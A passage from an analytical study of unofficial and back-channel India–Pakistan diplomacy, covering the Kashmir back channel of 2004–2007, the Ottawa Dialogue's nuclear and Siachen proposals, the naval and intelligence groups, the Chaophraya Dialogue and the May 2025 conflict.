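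Musharraf chose Tariq Aziz, a close aide, as his envoy. Aziz dealt first with Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, and then with Dixit. According to Kashmir Observer, Dixit may have been the first to suggest to Pakistan's foreign minister, Khurshid Mahmud Kasuri, an unconventional solution. After Dixit, Prime Minister Manmohan Singh's envoy was Satinder Lambah, a former high commissioner to Pakistan.

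*Toward a Kashmir Endgame?* (Jacob 2020) draws on interviews with officials from both countries. Lambah and Aziz met in third countries until early 2007, and each reported directly to his leader. On the Indian side, only Lambah, Singh and the national security adviser knew the details, while Aziz consulted a somewhat larger group. By late 2006 the two sides had exchanged "non-papers", unsigned documents that set out positions without committing anyone.

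They worked from ideas that Musharraf had released piecemeal between 2001 and 2006. Lambah (2023), in *When Pakistan Was Keen On A Kashmir Solution*, an extract from a memoir published after his death, gives four points:

- Military activity would stop, and troops would withdraw in stages.
- The region would govern itself.
- Representatives of India, Pakistan and Kashmir would form a joint mechanism to oversee self-government and handle matters beyond its scope.
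- People and goods would move between the two parts of Kashmir.

The formula avoided the question of who owned Kashmir. Pakistan would gain a say in the affairs of the whole region, and India would not have to give up any territory. Indian officials studied the points and decided that they could serve as a basis for negotiation, together with a speech Singh gave in Amritsar in March 2006. Singh held that the two countries could not redraw borders but could soften them through trade and travel.

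Musharraf wanted to focus on the Kashmir Valley, while India insisted on discussing the entire former princely state, including the northern areas that Pakistan controlled. Musharraf asked India to move its troops out of towns such as Srinagar and Baramulla. India was willing to leave some towns if violence and terrorism ended, but said its forces in the region also had to guard the border with China. Concern about China had also helped to defeat Pakistan's missile proposals, but here the negotiators could work around it because the troops in the towns were not facing China.

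The Friday Times' *When Kashmir Was Almost Resolved* summarises further terms from Kasuri's memoir. International observers could watch elections on both sides. The foreign ministers would meet every year to check progress, and the governments would review the whole agreement after fifteen years. The two countries would sign a treaty of peace, security and friendship once they had settled their other disputes.

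The two sides' accounts differ in places. According to Kasuri, the agreement would have strengthened Article 370, the part of India's constitution that gave Kashmir special status. Maharajakrishna Rasgotra, the former Indian foreign secretary who had led India's Neemrana team, wrote that Kashmir would get autonomy "like all other Indian states", which sounds like less. Rasgotra, whom Lambah quotes in Scroll's *The draft agreement and the transition*, also described the joint mechanism as covering only social and economic subjects, whereas Musharraf had wanted it to oversee self-government. Each side may have remembered the version it could defend at home, or the text may have been vague enough to allow both readings.

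### How close they came, and why the talks lapsed

Most accounts agree that the governments were planning a signing in 2007. The American journalist Steve Coll, who had described the talks in The New Yorker in 2009, gave the most dramatic version in a lecture, *The Perils of Peace* (2010). He said the envoys were in a Dubai hotel fixing the timetable of Singh's visit to Pakistan on the day in March 2007 when Musharraf dismissed the chief justice of Pakistan's Supreme Court. Former Pakistani officials told Jacob that the visit was due in June. In *Khurshid Mahmud Kasuri's Memoir*, a review in Open, Aiyar thought that another month without a crisis might have been enough.

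Although a ceremony was planned, Coll found it unclear how much the envoys had agreed about Kashmir, particularly about the powers of the joint body. He thought the two smaller territorial disputes, over the Siachen glacier and Sir Creek, a marshy inlet on the coast, were closer to resolution.

Pakistan's army drew much of its money and influence from the conflict, so its willingness to go along is harder to explain. Coll argued that the generals could see they would eventually be unable to keep up militarily, because India's economy was growing four or five percentage points faster each year than Pakistan's. The army also had little to show for its campaign in Kashmir. As evidence that the army was serious, Coll noted that militants almost stopped crossing the Line of Control into India in 2006. An American diplomatic cable published by Dawn relays reports that in March 2006 Pakistan's military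 intelligence service told militant leaders to lay down their arms and give the talks a chance.

Coll was inferring the generals' motives. When someone in the audience asked how widely officers shared this view, he conceded that this was the weakness in his argument. The journalists Adrian Levy and Cathy Scott-Clark have argued that Pakistan wanted a ceasefire only to preserve its arrangement with Washington and never meant to settle. Jacob disagreed when Sinha put this to him. He accepted that American pressure might have started the process, but said that Pakistan later became keener on a deal than India was.

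The dismissal of the chief justice set off protests by lawyers that destroyed Musharraf's authority within months. Pakistani officials say they asked India to wait until things calmed down. Indian officials had worried all along that Musharraf lacked the political support to carry out a deal, and they became more cautious. Rasgotra blamed the army, saying that General Ashfaq Kayani, who had supported the talks as Musharraf's deputy, withdrew his support when he became army chief in November 2007. But the signing had already been delayed by then, so Kayani's decision can explain only why nobody revived the deal. The attack on Mumbai a year later made a revival much harder.

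Secrecy had kept opposition parties, the press and rival ministries from wrecking the talks, but it also left the talks with few defenders. When the Pakistan People's Party replaced Musharraf's government, it said it could find no written record of them, although India had kept a full file. In another extract from the memoir, Lambah (2023) recounts that talks resumed after Nawaz Sharif returned to power in 2013, and that by the end of Singh's term in 2014 the draft "had been approved and was ready for signature". But he also mentions that Shahryar Khan, the Pakistani envoy and former Balusa member, suggested a change at their last meeting. Singh passed the file to Narendra Modi, whose office reviewed it and considered appointing a new envoy, then dropped the idea.

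### The formula and the earlier plans

The table sets the Study Group's plan and the Kathmandu recommendations beside the terms that Lambah, Kasuri and Rasgotra describe.

| Subject | Earlier unofficial plan | Back-channel terms | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of Control | Study Group: it stays until both governments agree to change it | No redrawing of borders | Close, but India had its own reasons to refuse any redrawing |
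| Status of Kashmir | Study Group: one or two sovereign entities without international personality | Self-government, but no independence | Partial; the back channel left out sovereignty |
| Troops | Study Group: no troops in the new entity | Staged withdrawals, tied to an end to violence | Similar aim, but an official Indian review after Kargil also wanted the army to do less counter-insurgency work |
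| Travel and trade | Study Group: free access to both countries. Pugwash: buses, roads and markets | Free movement and trade across the Line | Very close, but officials were already discussing a bus |
| Joint work | Pugwash: joint development and environmental projects | A joint mechanism | Loose; Pugwash suggested projects and not a standing body |
| Territory | Study Group: areas join according to their people's wishes, under international supervision | The governments define the units | None |
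| Guarantees | Study Group: India, Pakistan and international bodies | Yearly meetings of foreign ministers, and a review after fifteen years | None |

The plans are similar, and their dates make borrowing possible. But anyone who ruled out war, independence and a new border would arrive at the same points of agreement. If the Line cannot move and people on both sides resent it, the obvious remaining step is to make it easier to cross.

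The unusual details are more informative. None of the three men describes terms that include the Study Group's most distinctive idea, sovereignty without international personality. The closest match is a 2010 remark by Kasuri, quoted by Jacob, that placed Kashmir's future status somewhere between autonomy and independence. The Study Group's list of recommendations, in turn, does not include the fifteen-year review.

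One of the unofficial groups does seem to have borrowed wording from another. Kathwari told the Geneva workshop in 2002 that he wanted a "peaceful, honorable and feasible solution". Two years later the Kashmiris at Kathmandu issued a statement asking for solutions that were peaceful, honourable and feasible, in that order. The known terms of the draft agreement contain no similar match with either group's wording.

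### The ceasefires of 2003 and 2021

The back channel depended on a ceasefire the armies had already begun observing along the Line of Control in November 2003. The ceasefire followed four very tense years, including a standoff involving close to a million soldiers. Lambah later called respect for the ceasefire one of the two pillars of progress on Kashmir, along with Pakistan's promise not to let militants use its territory.

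The ceasefire more or less held until 2011. Firing then increased, and Jacob reports more violations in the first four months of 2020 than in any comparable period since 2003. In February 2021, the two armies' directors general of military operations announced that they would observe the ceasefire again. The United Arab Emirates' ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said his country had facilitated discreet meetings between the Indian and Pakistani intelligence chiefs. His account mentions no unofficial group, and if it is right, the governments again relied on officials with authority to bargain, with help from a friendly state.

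The renewal did not lead to a settlement. Dawn's *Engaging the enemy* describes a debate in Pakistan about whether it made sense to discuss Kashmir when India showed no sign of changing its position. By then India had ended the special status that Kasuri's version of the deal would have strengthened, and had stopped trade across the Line of Control. Jacob still considers the formula the best available basis, although he thinks those changes have made two of its four points much harder to achieve.

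### Did unofficial work prepare the ground?

In a speech in Srinagar in May 2014, printed in Outlook India's *A Possible Outline of a Solution*, Lambah said that the two countries had worked "without the knowledge, prompting and involvement of any third party". India rejects outside mediation on Kashmir, so its envoy would probably have said this in any case. The claim also does not seem quite true, since Jacob told Sinha of some evidence that Washington and London wanted a deal and encouraged both sides to continue. The published extracts from Lambah's memoir credit Musharraf and Singh with the ideas and mention no unofficial group. Negotiators do not always acknowledge where their ideas came from, but Lambah was one of the few people who knew, and his account does not support the view that unofficial groups contributed.

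The case that unofficial meetings helped prepare for the official talks is stronger when it is based on who attended them. Dixit took part in Pugwash a year before he became national security adviser and joined the back channel. His successor, M.K. Narayanan, had just spent several months in the CSIS group on nuclear risk, and was then one of the three Indians who knew the details of the Kashmir talks. Both had heard Pakistanis speak fairly freely not long before they had to judge a Pakistani offer. But they had also spent their careers in diplomacy and intelligence, so it is hard to say what the meetings added.

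Pugwash may have helped most by involving Kashmiris. Kasuri believed he could not win support in Pakistan for an agreement unless the great majority of Kashmiris accepted it, but official talks had almost never included them. During the back channel both governments consulted Kashmiri politicians, and Jacob found that most broadly accepted the formula's principles, with Geelani the main exception. The Kathmandu and Islamabad meetings let politicians from the two sides of the Line discuss such ideas with each other, which the governments could not easily have arranged officially. But the governments had other ways to learn what Kashmiris thought. Kasuri had met separatist leaders in Delhi in September 2004, three months before the Kathmandu meeting, even though India had informally asked him not to.

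The leaders bypassed the unofficial groups for the bargaining itself. Lambah thought a back channel needed trust between the negotiators, freedom to talk without a written record, and the complete confidence of the top leadership. A good unofficial dialogue can offer the first two, but not the leaders' backing. Lambah applied this last condition to himself in April 2017, when Modi's office asked him to carry a message to Sharif. He replied that such a visit was more valuable if the envoy publicly had the prime minister's confidence. He then learned that a businessman had already flown to Pakistan as an emissary, and he did not go.

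None of this fits the displacement explanation well. Both governments helped arrange the Kathmandu meeting while their officials were holding the Composite Dialogue and their envoys were starting talks on Kashmir. They used unofficial and official talks together when they wanted progress. The outcome fits the political-obstacle explanation better, but it also shows that the obstacle can weaken. For a year or two, Musharraf and apparently the army wanted a settlement, more because of India's growth and Musharraf's ambitions than because of workshop discussions.

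The draft's known terms did not limit nuclear weapons or missiles, though a settlement might have removed the Kashmir dispute from any later talks on missile restraint.

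## The Ottawa Dialogue and its agreed texts

In July 2011, the Indian and Pakistani members of the Ottawa Dialogue, a Track II project led by Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, agreed on a list of measures that included four limits on nuclear weapons. Neither the Neemrana group nor the back channel is known to have agreed on any such limits. In 2012, a related group worked out how both armies could leave the Siachen glacier. The two governments adopted neither plan. We can therefore use the Ottawa Dialogue's record to study what happens to a finished proposal, which we could not do with Neemrana's.

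### How Jones ran the dialogue

Jones had negotiated arms control treaties for the Canadian government and noticed that officials with rigid instructions struggled to have a real conversation. He started the project in 2007 and spent more than a year planning and recruiting before the first full meeting, in Ottawa in April 2009. He told Rediff in 2010 that he had wanted a cross-section of opinion, including "skeptics".

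*'Ottawa Dialogue'* (Jacob, 2010) lists sixteen people at the June 2010 meeting in Copenhagen, Jacob among them. Half were retired diplomats or officers, including three former foreign secretaries and a former head of the command that runs India's nuclear forces. The rest came from universities and research institutes. Shah had recommended roughly this mixture for Neemrana thirteen years earlier.

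Jones calls the choice between well-connected insiders and independent thinkers the "autonomy dilemma". He knows of no easy answer, except to watch for when a discussion turns into an exchange of official positions. He also thinks Montville was wrong to call this work "diplomacy", because members should never imagine that they are negotiating in secret.

The project had separate groups for different subjects. In 2012, CIPS's *Afghan President Hamid Karzai Endorses Ottawa Dialogue* listed groups on nuclear stability, conventional forces, maritime matters and Afghanistan. Retired intelligence officials also had a group. Some people sat in more than one group, but most participants in the naval talks were retired naval officers.

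About seventy people took part, many of them former officials still in touch with their successors. "We try to feed our ideas into the process quietly," Jones told the University of Ottawa. The groups kept their discussions confidential but often published what they had agreed, and they timed it well. Klotz pointed out in *India, Pakistan, and Nuclear Confidence Building* that the nuclear group met in December 2011, two weeks before official experts were due to discuss the same subjects.

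Denmark's foreign ministry and a centre at the American military's National Defense University in Washington funded the dialogue. Jones's rule was to refuse money with conditions attached and to be open about who was paying. That probably would not have satisfied those who had objected to American funding in the 1990s.

### The nuclear texts

When the nuclear group met in Copenhagen in June 2010, India had not resumed the full official dialogue it suspended after the Mumbai attack. The members agreed on five measures, which Oneindia's *University of Ottawa organises Indo-Pak nuke ties discussion* (2010) reproduced from a Canadian press release:

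- a shared lexicon of nuclear terms;
- nuclear weapons kept at the lowest possible alert level in peacetime;
- nuclear risk reduction centres, at first to send the notices that existing agreements require;
- official discussion of how new technologies affect stability;
- advance notice of cruise missile tests as well as ballistic ones.

They also urged the governments to resume official talks and protect them from political events. Jones told Rediff afterwards that the two countries needed an agreement that their weapons "shouldn't go beyond a certain number", but the five measures did not include such a limit.

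The members went further a year later at Stanford University in Palo Alto. *Nuclear Confidence-building in South Asia* (Jacob, 2011) contains their full statement, which has more than twenty measures. Four would have limited weapons. Neither country would deploy tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. Both would retire their shortest-range missiles, Pakistan's Hatf 1 and India's Prithvi 1. The next models, Hatf 2 and Prithvi 2, would carry only conventional warheads. Neither country would put several nuclear warheads on one missile.

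Pakistan had first tested Nasr, its battlefield nuclear missile, that April, so retired Pakistani officers and diplomats were endorsing a ban on deploying a weapon their own army had just begun to test. Shah's critics had complained that Neemrana's members recited the official line, but the Ottawa members departed from it on this point. The limits on short-range missiles also avoided India's usual objection about China.

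The members offered the list only as measures that "could be considered by the governments", and they accepted that some would have to wait until relations improved. Ernie Regehr, a Canadian who observed the meeting, wrote in Disarming Conflict's *The Mumbai attacks, South Asia's nuclear confrontation, and the "Ottawa Dialogue"* (2011) that the members had drawn up the list for the two foreign secretaries to consider in their talks.

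By December 2011 the group was again focusing mainly on communication and warnings. It wanted hotlines staffed around the clock, secure video links and a dedicated line between the two national security advisers. It also renamed the risk reduction centre a "strategic risk management unit", presumably to make it easier to accept. On weapons, it asked the governments to discuss keeping future forces as small as their security allowed.

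The official experts then met and recommended extending the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents. They promised to "explore possibilities" for further measures. Jacob complained in The Hindu that the governments had achieved nothing substantial on nuclear stability in twelve years. In June 2012 the group sent more recommendations for the next official round, which took place in December and was the last.

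The University of Ottawa's *India–Pakistan experts agree on steps to lower nuclear tension* (2013) announced in October that the members had agreed on a document called Elements of Strategic Stability in South Asia. The announcement describes it only in general terms, as a series of steps to lower tension over the two arsenals and achieve "stabilizing reductions in their resources". Reductions would go beyond anything in the 2010 statement. But the official experts had stopped meeting ten months earlier, so no official forum existed to consider the document. The two governments have not since agreed to reduce either arsenal.

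The table compares the 2010 measures and the 2011 limits with what the governments have done since.

| Recommendation | Year first agreed | Official action since |
|---|---|---|
| Shared lexicon of nuclear terms | 2010 | No joint lexicon announced |
| Lowest possible alert level in peacetime | 2010 | No joint commitment |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres | 2010 | Not set up |
| Official talks on new technologies | 2010 | No regular talks; expert meetings ended in December 2012 |
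| Notice of cruise missile tests | 2010 | Agreement still covers only ballistic missiles |
| No deployment of tactical nuclear weapons | 2011 | No agreement; Pakistan went on developing Nasr |
| Retire or convert the shortest-range missiles | 2011 | No agreement |
| No missiles with several nuclear warheads | 2011 | Pakistan announced a test of such a missile in 2017, and India did in 2024 |

The request to resume official talks is the best candidate for a success. In February 2011, eight months after Copenhagen, the foreign secretaries agreed to do so. But both governments had been holding preparatory meetings for a year, and almost anyone would have advised restarting talks. The two national security advisers were also in direct contact by 2018, though advisers had handled the Kashmir back channel long before the group suggested a line between them.

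The governments also ignored repeated requests for notice of cruise missile tests, which would have required little of them. The nuclear group asked in 2010 and twice in 2011, and the conventional-forces group asked again in 2012. Repetition may have made such proposals easier to ignore. SIPRI (2021), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, cites a finding that the troubled history of confidence-building measures (CBMs) has contributed to "CBM fatigue". The CSIS group had already recommended the risk reduction centres in 2004, and Feroz Khan, the retired Pakistani brigadier, belonged to both groups.

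### The plan to leave Siachen

The Siachen glacier lies in the Karakoram mountains, beyond map point NJ 9842, where the agreed military line between the two countries stops. Indian troops have held the high ground there, the Saltoro Ridge, since 1984. Terrain and altitude have caused more casualties than fighting, according to *Demilitarisation of the Siachen Conflict Zone* (Kanwal, 2012). In April 2012 an avalanche killed about 130 Pakistani soldiers at a battalion headquarters. Pakistan's army chief, General Kayani, then said publicly that Pakistan was ready to demilitarise the area.

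A group of retired officers and diplomats was already discussing the glacier. The University of Ottawa had organised it with the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington. Jehangir Karamat, the former Pakistani army chief, and Shashi Tyagi, a former head of the Indian air force, chaired it. At a meeting in Bangkok that February, some members were still repeating familiar official arguments about Siachen, one member recalled in the Atlantic Council's *Dealing with Strategic Uncertainty*. By late September, in Lahore, the group had a joint text.

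The official dispute was largely about what should happen first. India wanted Pakistan to acknowledge the positions that each army held, known as the Actual Ground Position Line, before any troops moved. Pakistan wanted India to withdraw. The Pakistani members feared that once they had authenticated the line, India would stop talking, according to Vice Admiral A.K. Singh, an Indian member whose article the Atlantic Council republished. The group therefore tied everything together. Under Atlantic Council's *Siachen Proposal* (2012), the two governments would accept a single package:

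- a joint commission would draw the line beyond NJ 9842;
- the two sides would jointly record their present positions and exchange the records;
- they would agree on where the troops would go, and on a timetable;
- each side would remove its munitions, equipment and waste before withdrawing;
- both would monitor the withdrawal and the empty zone afterwards.

Either side could take "punitive action" if the other broke its word. Foreign personnel could enter only if both governments agreed.

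Troops could move only between May and September because of the weather. The armies would first withdraw the medium artillery near the base camps, then the soldiers and field guns at the forward posts. They would next clear the supply camps, beginning with those on or near the glacier, and finally the base camps, which they could dismantle or hand over to scientists.

To verify all this, one Indian and one Pakistani helicopter would meet at an agreed place and fly along the front together, photographing the abandoned posts. Either side could ask to land and look. Where posts were in sight of each other, the two armies would coordinate their withdrawal so that each could watch the other leave. Heavy weapons that could not be moved immediately would stay in place under joint inspection. Neither side would interfere with the other's means of surveillance, such as satellites.

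The group thought that a quick, secret return was very unlikely, because soldiers at that height depend on a supply line and aircraft are easy to see. Monitors should therefore concentrate on supplies. But the group noted that all of India's supplies pass through one place, Dzingrulma, while Pakistan has several routes through civilian villages, so the Indian side would be easier to watch. That can't have reassured Indian officers who expected Pakistan to cheat.

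This scheme was much more complete than the lists of sensors that visiting scholars had produced at Sandia. It was also arms control, in the sense of limiting deployment, because it would have removed troops and artillery from a disputed area. But it left joint bodies to decide the position of the line, the troops' destinations and the exact timetable, and a dispute over any of these could have stopped the withdrawal.

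### Objections in India

The Indian Army feared that Pakistan would break the agreement and send soldiers disguised as militants to seize the ridge, according to an article published by the Centre for Policy Research, an Indian institute. Pakistan had done something similar at Kargil in 1999. *Siachen* (Katoch 2012) compared Kayani's offer to a thief's promise to jump down from the balcony if the owner moves out of the flat. As an argument for withdrawal, Kanwal, a retired brigadier who belonged to the group, pointed out that the ceasefire there had held quite well since 2003.

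Singh raised the most awkward objections, although he had joined the consensus. He wrote that the group had settled how to leave Siachen, but that the Indian government would have to explain why it should leave at all, and when. India held the dominant ground, which in his view kept Chinese and Pakistani forces from linking up. It had lost 814 soldiers there since 1984 but could now stay indefinitely. It had given back another captured position, the Haji Pir Pass, and might never recover the ridge if Pakistan took it. Singh thought only the next government could decide when to leave, since elections were approaching.

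Others attacked the members themselves. A writer in Indian Defence Review argued that the Indian government must have known about the meeting but had given the retired officers no mandate, and repeated a description of them as "questionable intermediaries".

Karamat and Tyagi promised to give the group's report to their governments. Neither government seems to have replied in public, and both armies are still at Siachen. In January 2013, less than four months after the Lahore meeting, India put official talks on hold over the killing of its soldiers on the Line of Control.

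The political-obstacle explanation fits this case well because we can identify whose interest stood in the way. Pakistan's army chief had said that he wanted to leave Siachen, but India's army did not want to give up the ridge. A better verification scheme might have eased the fear of cheating, but it would not have answered Singh's question about why India should leave. The obstacle was probably not permanent. Coll judged that the back-channel envoys were close to settling the Siachen dispute in 2007, before the Mumbai attack and Musharraf's fall.

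The officers' wider report, the Atlantic Council's *India-Pakistan Military CBMs project* (2012), was more cautious. The group wrote that Track II should "push ahead" of official talks, but most members feared that reopening working agreements could mean losing them, so they left the informal ceasefire and the pledge on nuclear sites alone. Some doubted that every command, especially in the navies and air forces, knew about the 1991 rules on exercises. A government could act on that kind of information without negotiating.

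The group also proposed that when any crisis begins, diplomats from both sides should meet immediately and both militaries should keep their forces in place. After the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, India cut diplomatic staff instead, and fighting began within weeks.

### The naval officers and the fishermen

A decade earlier, Jones had seen talks between retired naval officers produce a more tangible result. The talks grew out of research that Ayesha Siddiqa, a former director of naval research for Pakistan's navy, did at Sandia's monitoring centre. She and David Griffiths of Dalhousie University in Canada decided to act on her conclusions. In January 2001 they, Jones and a Malaysian institute brought retired officers, including former heads of both navies, to Lumut in Malaysia.

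One subject was the fishermen each country imprisoned for straying near the unsettled sea boundary. In Dalhousie University's *Confidence and Cooperation in South Asian Waters* (2014), the organisers credit the Lumut meeting with the release of almost 600 of them. At a follow-up meeting that July, Siddiqa passed on word from a retired Indian navy chief that India would no longer arrest fishermen near the disputed boundary. The arrests had resumed by spring 2002, though in much smaller numbers, according to Dalhousie University's *Dalhousie Symposium on Confidence and Co-operation in South Asian Waters* (2002).

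Former navy chiefs could plausibly have brought about the fishermen's release. They knew whom to call, and neither state had to give up anything it valued. But nobody has described the steps between the meeting and the release. Both governments also had their own reason for friendly gestures, because their leaders were preparing for a summit at Agra in July 2001. The unofficial meeting may have supplied the idea or only some encouragement. Even so, few other unofficial meetings between the two countries have been linked to a result as concrete.

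The naval group also drafted the agreement on preventing incidents at sea that the governments had promised each other at Lahore. In 2002 its members compared four existing agreements and preferred the one between Malaysia and Indonesia, because ships could follow it in disputed waters without weakening either country's claim. They proposed their draft in 2003. According to the military group's 2012 report, both governments received the text and used it as the basis for an official exchange.

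This is better evidence of transfer than Krepon gave for the Stimson workshops, because it identifies a document and where it went. However, the governments did not sign an agreement. Officials discussed a draft in December 2012 and left several points open, none of which the naval group considered insoluble (Dalhousie University's *Confidence and Cooperation in South Asian Waters* (2013)). The Stimson Center's *Surface Tension* (2024) was still calling for an agreement.

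Technical help went more smoothly. In 2005 the project arranged seminars for Indian and Pakistani officials on how to claim rights over the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Each government could gain from such a claim without conceding anything to the other. By 2015 both countries had filed claims that did not conflict, and the group dropped the subject from its agenda.

The naval group depended on foreign money and held no symposium between March 2007 and April 2010 because it lacked funding. That period included the Mumbai attack and most of the official freeze that followed. If the contact explanation is right, the group should have been most useful then.

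### The retired spy chiefs

The intelligence group brought together people who had spent their careers working against each other. They wrote a series of agreed papers on India–Pakistan relations, but a book by two members became far better known. A.S. Dulat had run India's foreign intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, and Asad Durrani had run Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence. The two men began recording conversations with the journalist Aditya Sinha in May 2016, after a group meeting in Istanbul, and later continued in Bangkok and Kathmandu.

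According to Sinha in *Espionage Diary*, both men had doubts along the way, and Durrani was "getting cold feet". HarperCollins published *The Spy Chronicles* in 2018. The Indian magazine gfiles found no startling revelations in it and called it a "compendium of gossip".

Pakistan's army summoned Durrani to headquarters in May 2018 and opened an inquiry, and the government barred him from leaving the country. Krepon, writing in Arms Control Wonk that August, called the affair "a tempest in a teapot", but in February 2019 the army's spokesman announced that Durrani had violated the military code of conduct and would lose his pension and other benefits.

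Durrani got into trouble over a published book, and the group's confidential papers do not seem to have harmed anyone. That supports Jones's insistence on privacy. But Durrani's case also shows other retired Pakistani officers what could happen if they argued in public for ideas they had accepted in private, and Kaye's filtering stage depends on people making such arguments.

### What should count as success

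Jones has been fairly consistent about how to judge this work. In 2010 he told Rediff that effectiveness meant "developing ideas and transferring them to the government", and that nobody running a dialogue controls what governments do next. Signs of success would include the governments adopting the ideas, or talking to each other and starting to think about further measures. In 2013 he added that ideas do best at the rare moments when officials are looking for new ones, and that Track II can help create such moments by building a group of credible people who argue for change.

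It is reasonable not to blame a facilitator for a government's decision, but handing over an idea is too easy a measure of success. A dialogue full of former foreign secretaries can hardly fail by it, since they can always get a paper to their old ministry. The University of Ottawa calls the India–Pakistan project one of Jones's "longest-running and most successful", which is true by this measure but gives a funder little evidence about whether the danger of war has fallen. Official discussion is a harder test. The naval draft passed it, and the nuclear experts met in 2011 and 2012 but then stopped. Jones concedes that it is difficult to gauge a "long-term, hidden process", and he now favours including some serving officials.

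A sceptic can also reply that retired people can agree easily because they do not face the problems that made their governments refuse. This objection is more serious than the gibe, mentioned by Krepon, that such meetings are "boondoggles for retirees". A retired admiral who accepts a ban on battlefield nuclear weapons does not have to find another way to stop Indian tanks, or defend the decision to an angry parliament. Agreement in Palo Alto or Lahore is therefore little evidence of what the governments could have accepted.

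The reply is mostly right, although Durrani lost a pension and Indian critics questioned the loyalty of the Siachen group. More narrowly, the texts do show that people who had commanded nuclear forces and run foreign ministries could find limits that both sides thought worth considering, and could work out how to check a withdrawal from Siachen. Ignorance and poor drafting were therefore not the main reasons the governments signed nothing. Singh could endorse the Siachen plan and leave his government to explain why India should withdraw, but a serving minister would have had to answer that question.

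## Meetings while official talks were stopped

Even if the governments ignored every proposal, unofficial meetings could still have been useful for keeping people in touch while officials were not talking. They should have been most useful during two freezes in official contact. India suspended official talks for more than two years after the Mumbai attack of November 2008, and the two governments have had hardly any diplomatic contact since they fought in May 2025. The Neemrana group had apparently lapsed by 2025, but the Chaophraya Dialogue met during both freezes.

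### The Chaophraya Dialogue

It is not clear whether this dialogue began before or after the Mumbai attack. Pakistan Today's *Indo-Pak Chaophraya Dialogue continues to gain strength* (2012) dates the start to before the attack, but also describes the dialogue as close to entering its fifth year in December 2012, which would mean it began in early 2009. The organisers may have planned it before the attack and held the first round afterwards.

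In 2010 the organisers were the Jinnah Institute in Islamabad and the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies in New Delhi. The Australia India Institute in Melbourne had replaced the Delhi institute by October 2011. The group now calls itself the Chao Track, and the Jinnah Institute runs it with another Delhi organisation, the Council for Strategic and Defence Research. The Jinnah Institute's *Chaophraya Dialogues 7 & 8* (2011), its account of the two rounds held in Bangkok that October, lists the participants but not the funders.

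Dawn reported that the sixth round would open in Bangkok in late January 2011, with nuclear safety and the resumption of official talks on the agenda. In early February, the foreign secretaries agreed to resume full talks. The group therefore held most or all of its first six rounds during the freeze, which is good evidence that unofficial contact can continue when official contact stops. However, the retired naval officers could not afford to meet for much of that time.

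It is harder to tell whether the governments learned anything from those rounds. The organisers encouraged participants to share their conclusions with their governments. In December 2010 an Indian member of parliament, Asaduddin Owaisi, asked what the government was doing about the group's latest suggestions, which included visits between the heads of the armed forces, similar exchanges between intelligence agencies, and easier visas. The minister replied that the government had seen media reports of the meeting and "considers the views of members of civil society" when it makes foreign policy (Lok Sabha, *Bilateral Dialogue*, 2010). This committed the government to nothing, and nothing in the reply indicated that participants had briefed the ministry, though a minister might not have wanted to admit to a briefing in public.

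The organisers also claim some influence on policy. The Jinnah Institute counts the use of Track II language in official Pakistani statements as a success, but gives no example. Pakistan Today credits sustained Track II efforts with easier visas and trade. The group had asked for easier visas in 2010, so some influence is possible. But by October 2011 official talks had been running again for eight months, and participants were already welcoming government steps on business visas and trade. Participants also needed visas to meet, so they had an obvious reason to ask for easier ones.

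The group drew on a wider range of people than Neemrana did. The seventh round included four serving members of parliament, two from each country, as well as retired ambassadors, retired officers and A.S. Dulat, the former Indian intelligence chief. The eighth round was mainly for journalists, according to *India Pakistan Chaophraya Dialogue 8*, an account by the Indian trade research centre CUTS CITEE. Editors and columnists from papers such as Dawn and The Hindu asked that each country's newspapers and news channels be available in the other. Kaye's filtering stage depends on people like these because they can take an idea from a conference to the public.

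The Chaophraya participants had few proposals on nuclear weapons to take to their governments. In July 2011 the Ottawa Dialogue had agreed on four limits. Three months later the Chaophraya participants, who included Happymon Jacob from the Ottawa group, asked the governments only to "explore nuclear and conventional CBMs" (confidence-building measures). Their statements also covered Kashmir, terrorism, Afghanistan, trade, medicines, car parts and water. Much of this was so general that a government could agree with it without taking any specific action.

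The participants also asked both governments to record all their discussions on Kashmir, including those in the back channel, so that they could release the details later. This was good advice, because Pakistan's government had said in 2008 that it could find no written record of the back channel.

### What the group did in later crises

In March 2016, almost eleven weeks after the attack on the Pathankot air base, the Chaophraya group met for the eighteenth time. Pakistan Link's *Pakistan, India civil society leaders call for revival of talks* (2016) reproduces the group's communiqué, which commended both governments for a "mature and constructive response". The participants hoped the two prime ministers would use a summit in Washington that month to revive the dialogue they had postponed. They also proposed speeding up visas with a database of travellers whom both countries had already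 checked.

The governments were already in contact at the time. Their national security advisers were in touch, India's foreign minister had just met her Pakistani counterpart in Nepal, and Pakistani investigators were due in India a week later. The group could add encouragement and some ideas, but official channels already carried the important messages. The new official dialogue never began. The participants had only expressed hope that it would, so this does not prove that they had misread their governments, but their access evidently did not help them change the outcome.

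Another serious crisis began with the Pulwama bombing in February 2019. That October, Peter Jones joined retired officials and policy specialists at the Jinnah Institute for a private discussion of what Track II could do during a conflict. *The Future of Dialogue and Escalation Dynamics in a Nuclear South Asia* (Jinnah Institute, 2019) reports that they thought Track II helped important people understand each other, but agreed that lasting progress was possible only if governments were willing to manage the conflict. People who run such dialogues have reason to claim more than this, so the admission is fairly persuasive support for the political-obstacle explanation.

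The Chao Track met again in Bangkok in October 2024. Jinnah Institute's *The Chao Track* (2024) reports that participants discussed reviving back-channel diplomacy and improving communication at the border. Six months later, India and Pakistan were in the kind of crisis these measures were meant to help with.

### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May launched Operation Sindoor, a set of strikes inside Pakistan. The two countries attacked each other with missiles and drones until 10 May, according to The Financial Express' *India, Pakistan 'held backchannel talks' after Op Sindoor* (2026).

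India says the two armies' directors general of military operations arranged the halt in fighting directly. Nobody seems to dispute that the officers spoke, but there is disagreement about why both governments were ready to stop. Farwa Aamer, writing for the Asia Society, an American organisation, judges that neither side managed the crisis on its own and credits a late but significant outside intervention. India publicly denies that any third party was involved, while Pakistan readily says one was.

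These accounts conflict less than the two governments suggest. Foreign governments could have pressed the leaders to stop, and the two officers could then have agreed on when the firing would end. India consistently objects to mediation and would probably have denied it whether or not it happened. Pakistan has long wanted outsiders involved, so it had a reason to give them plenty of credit.

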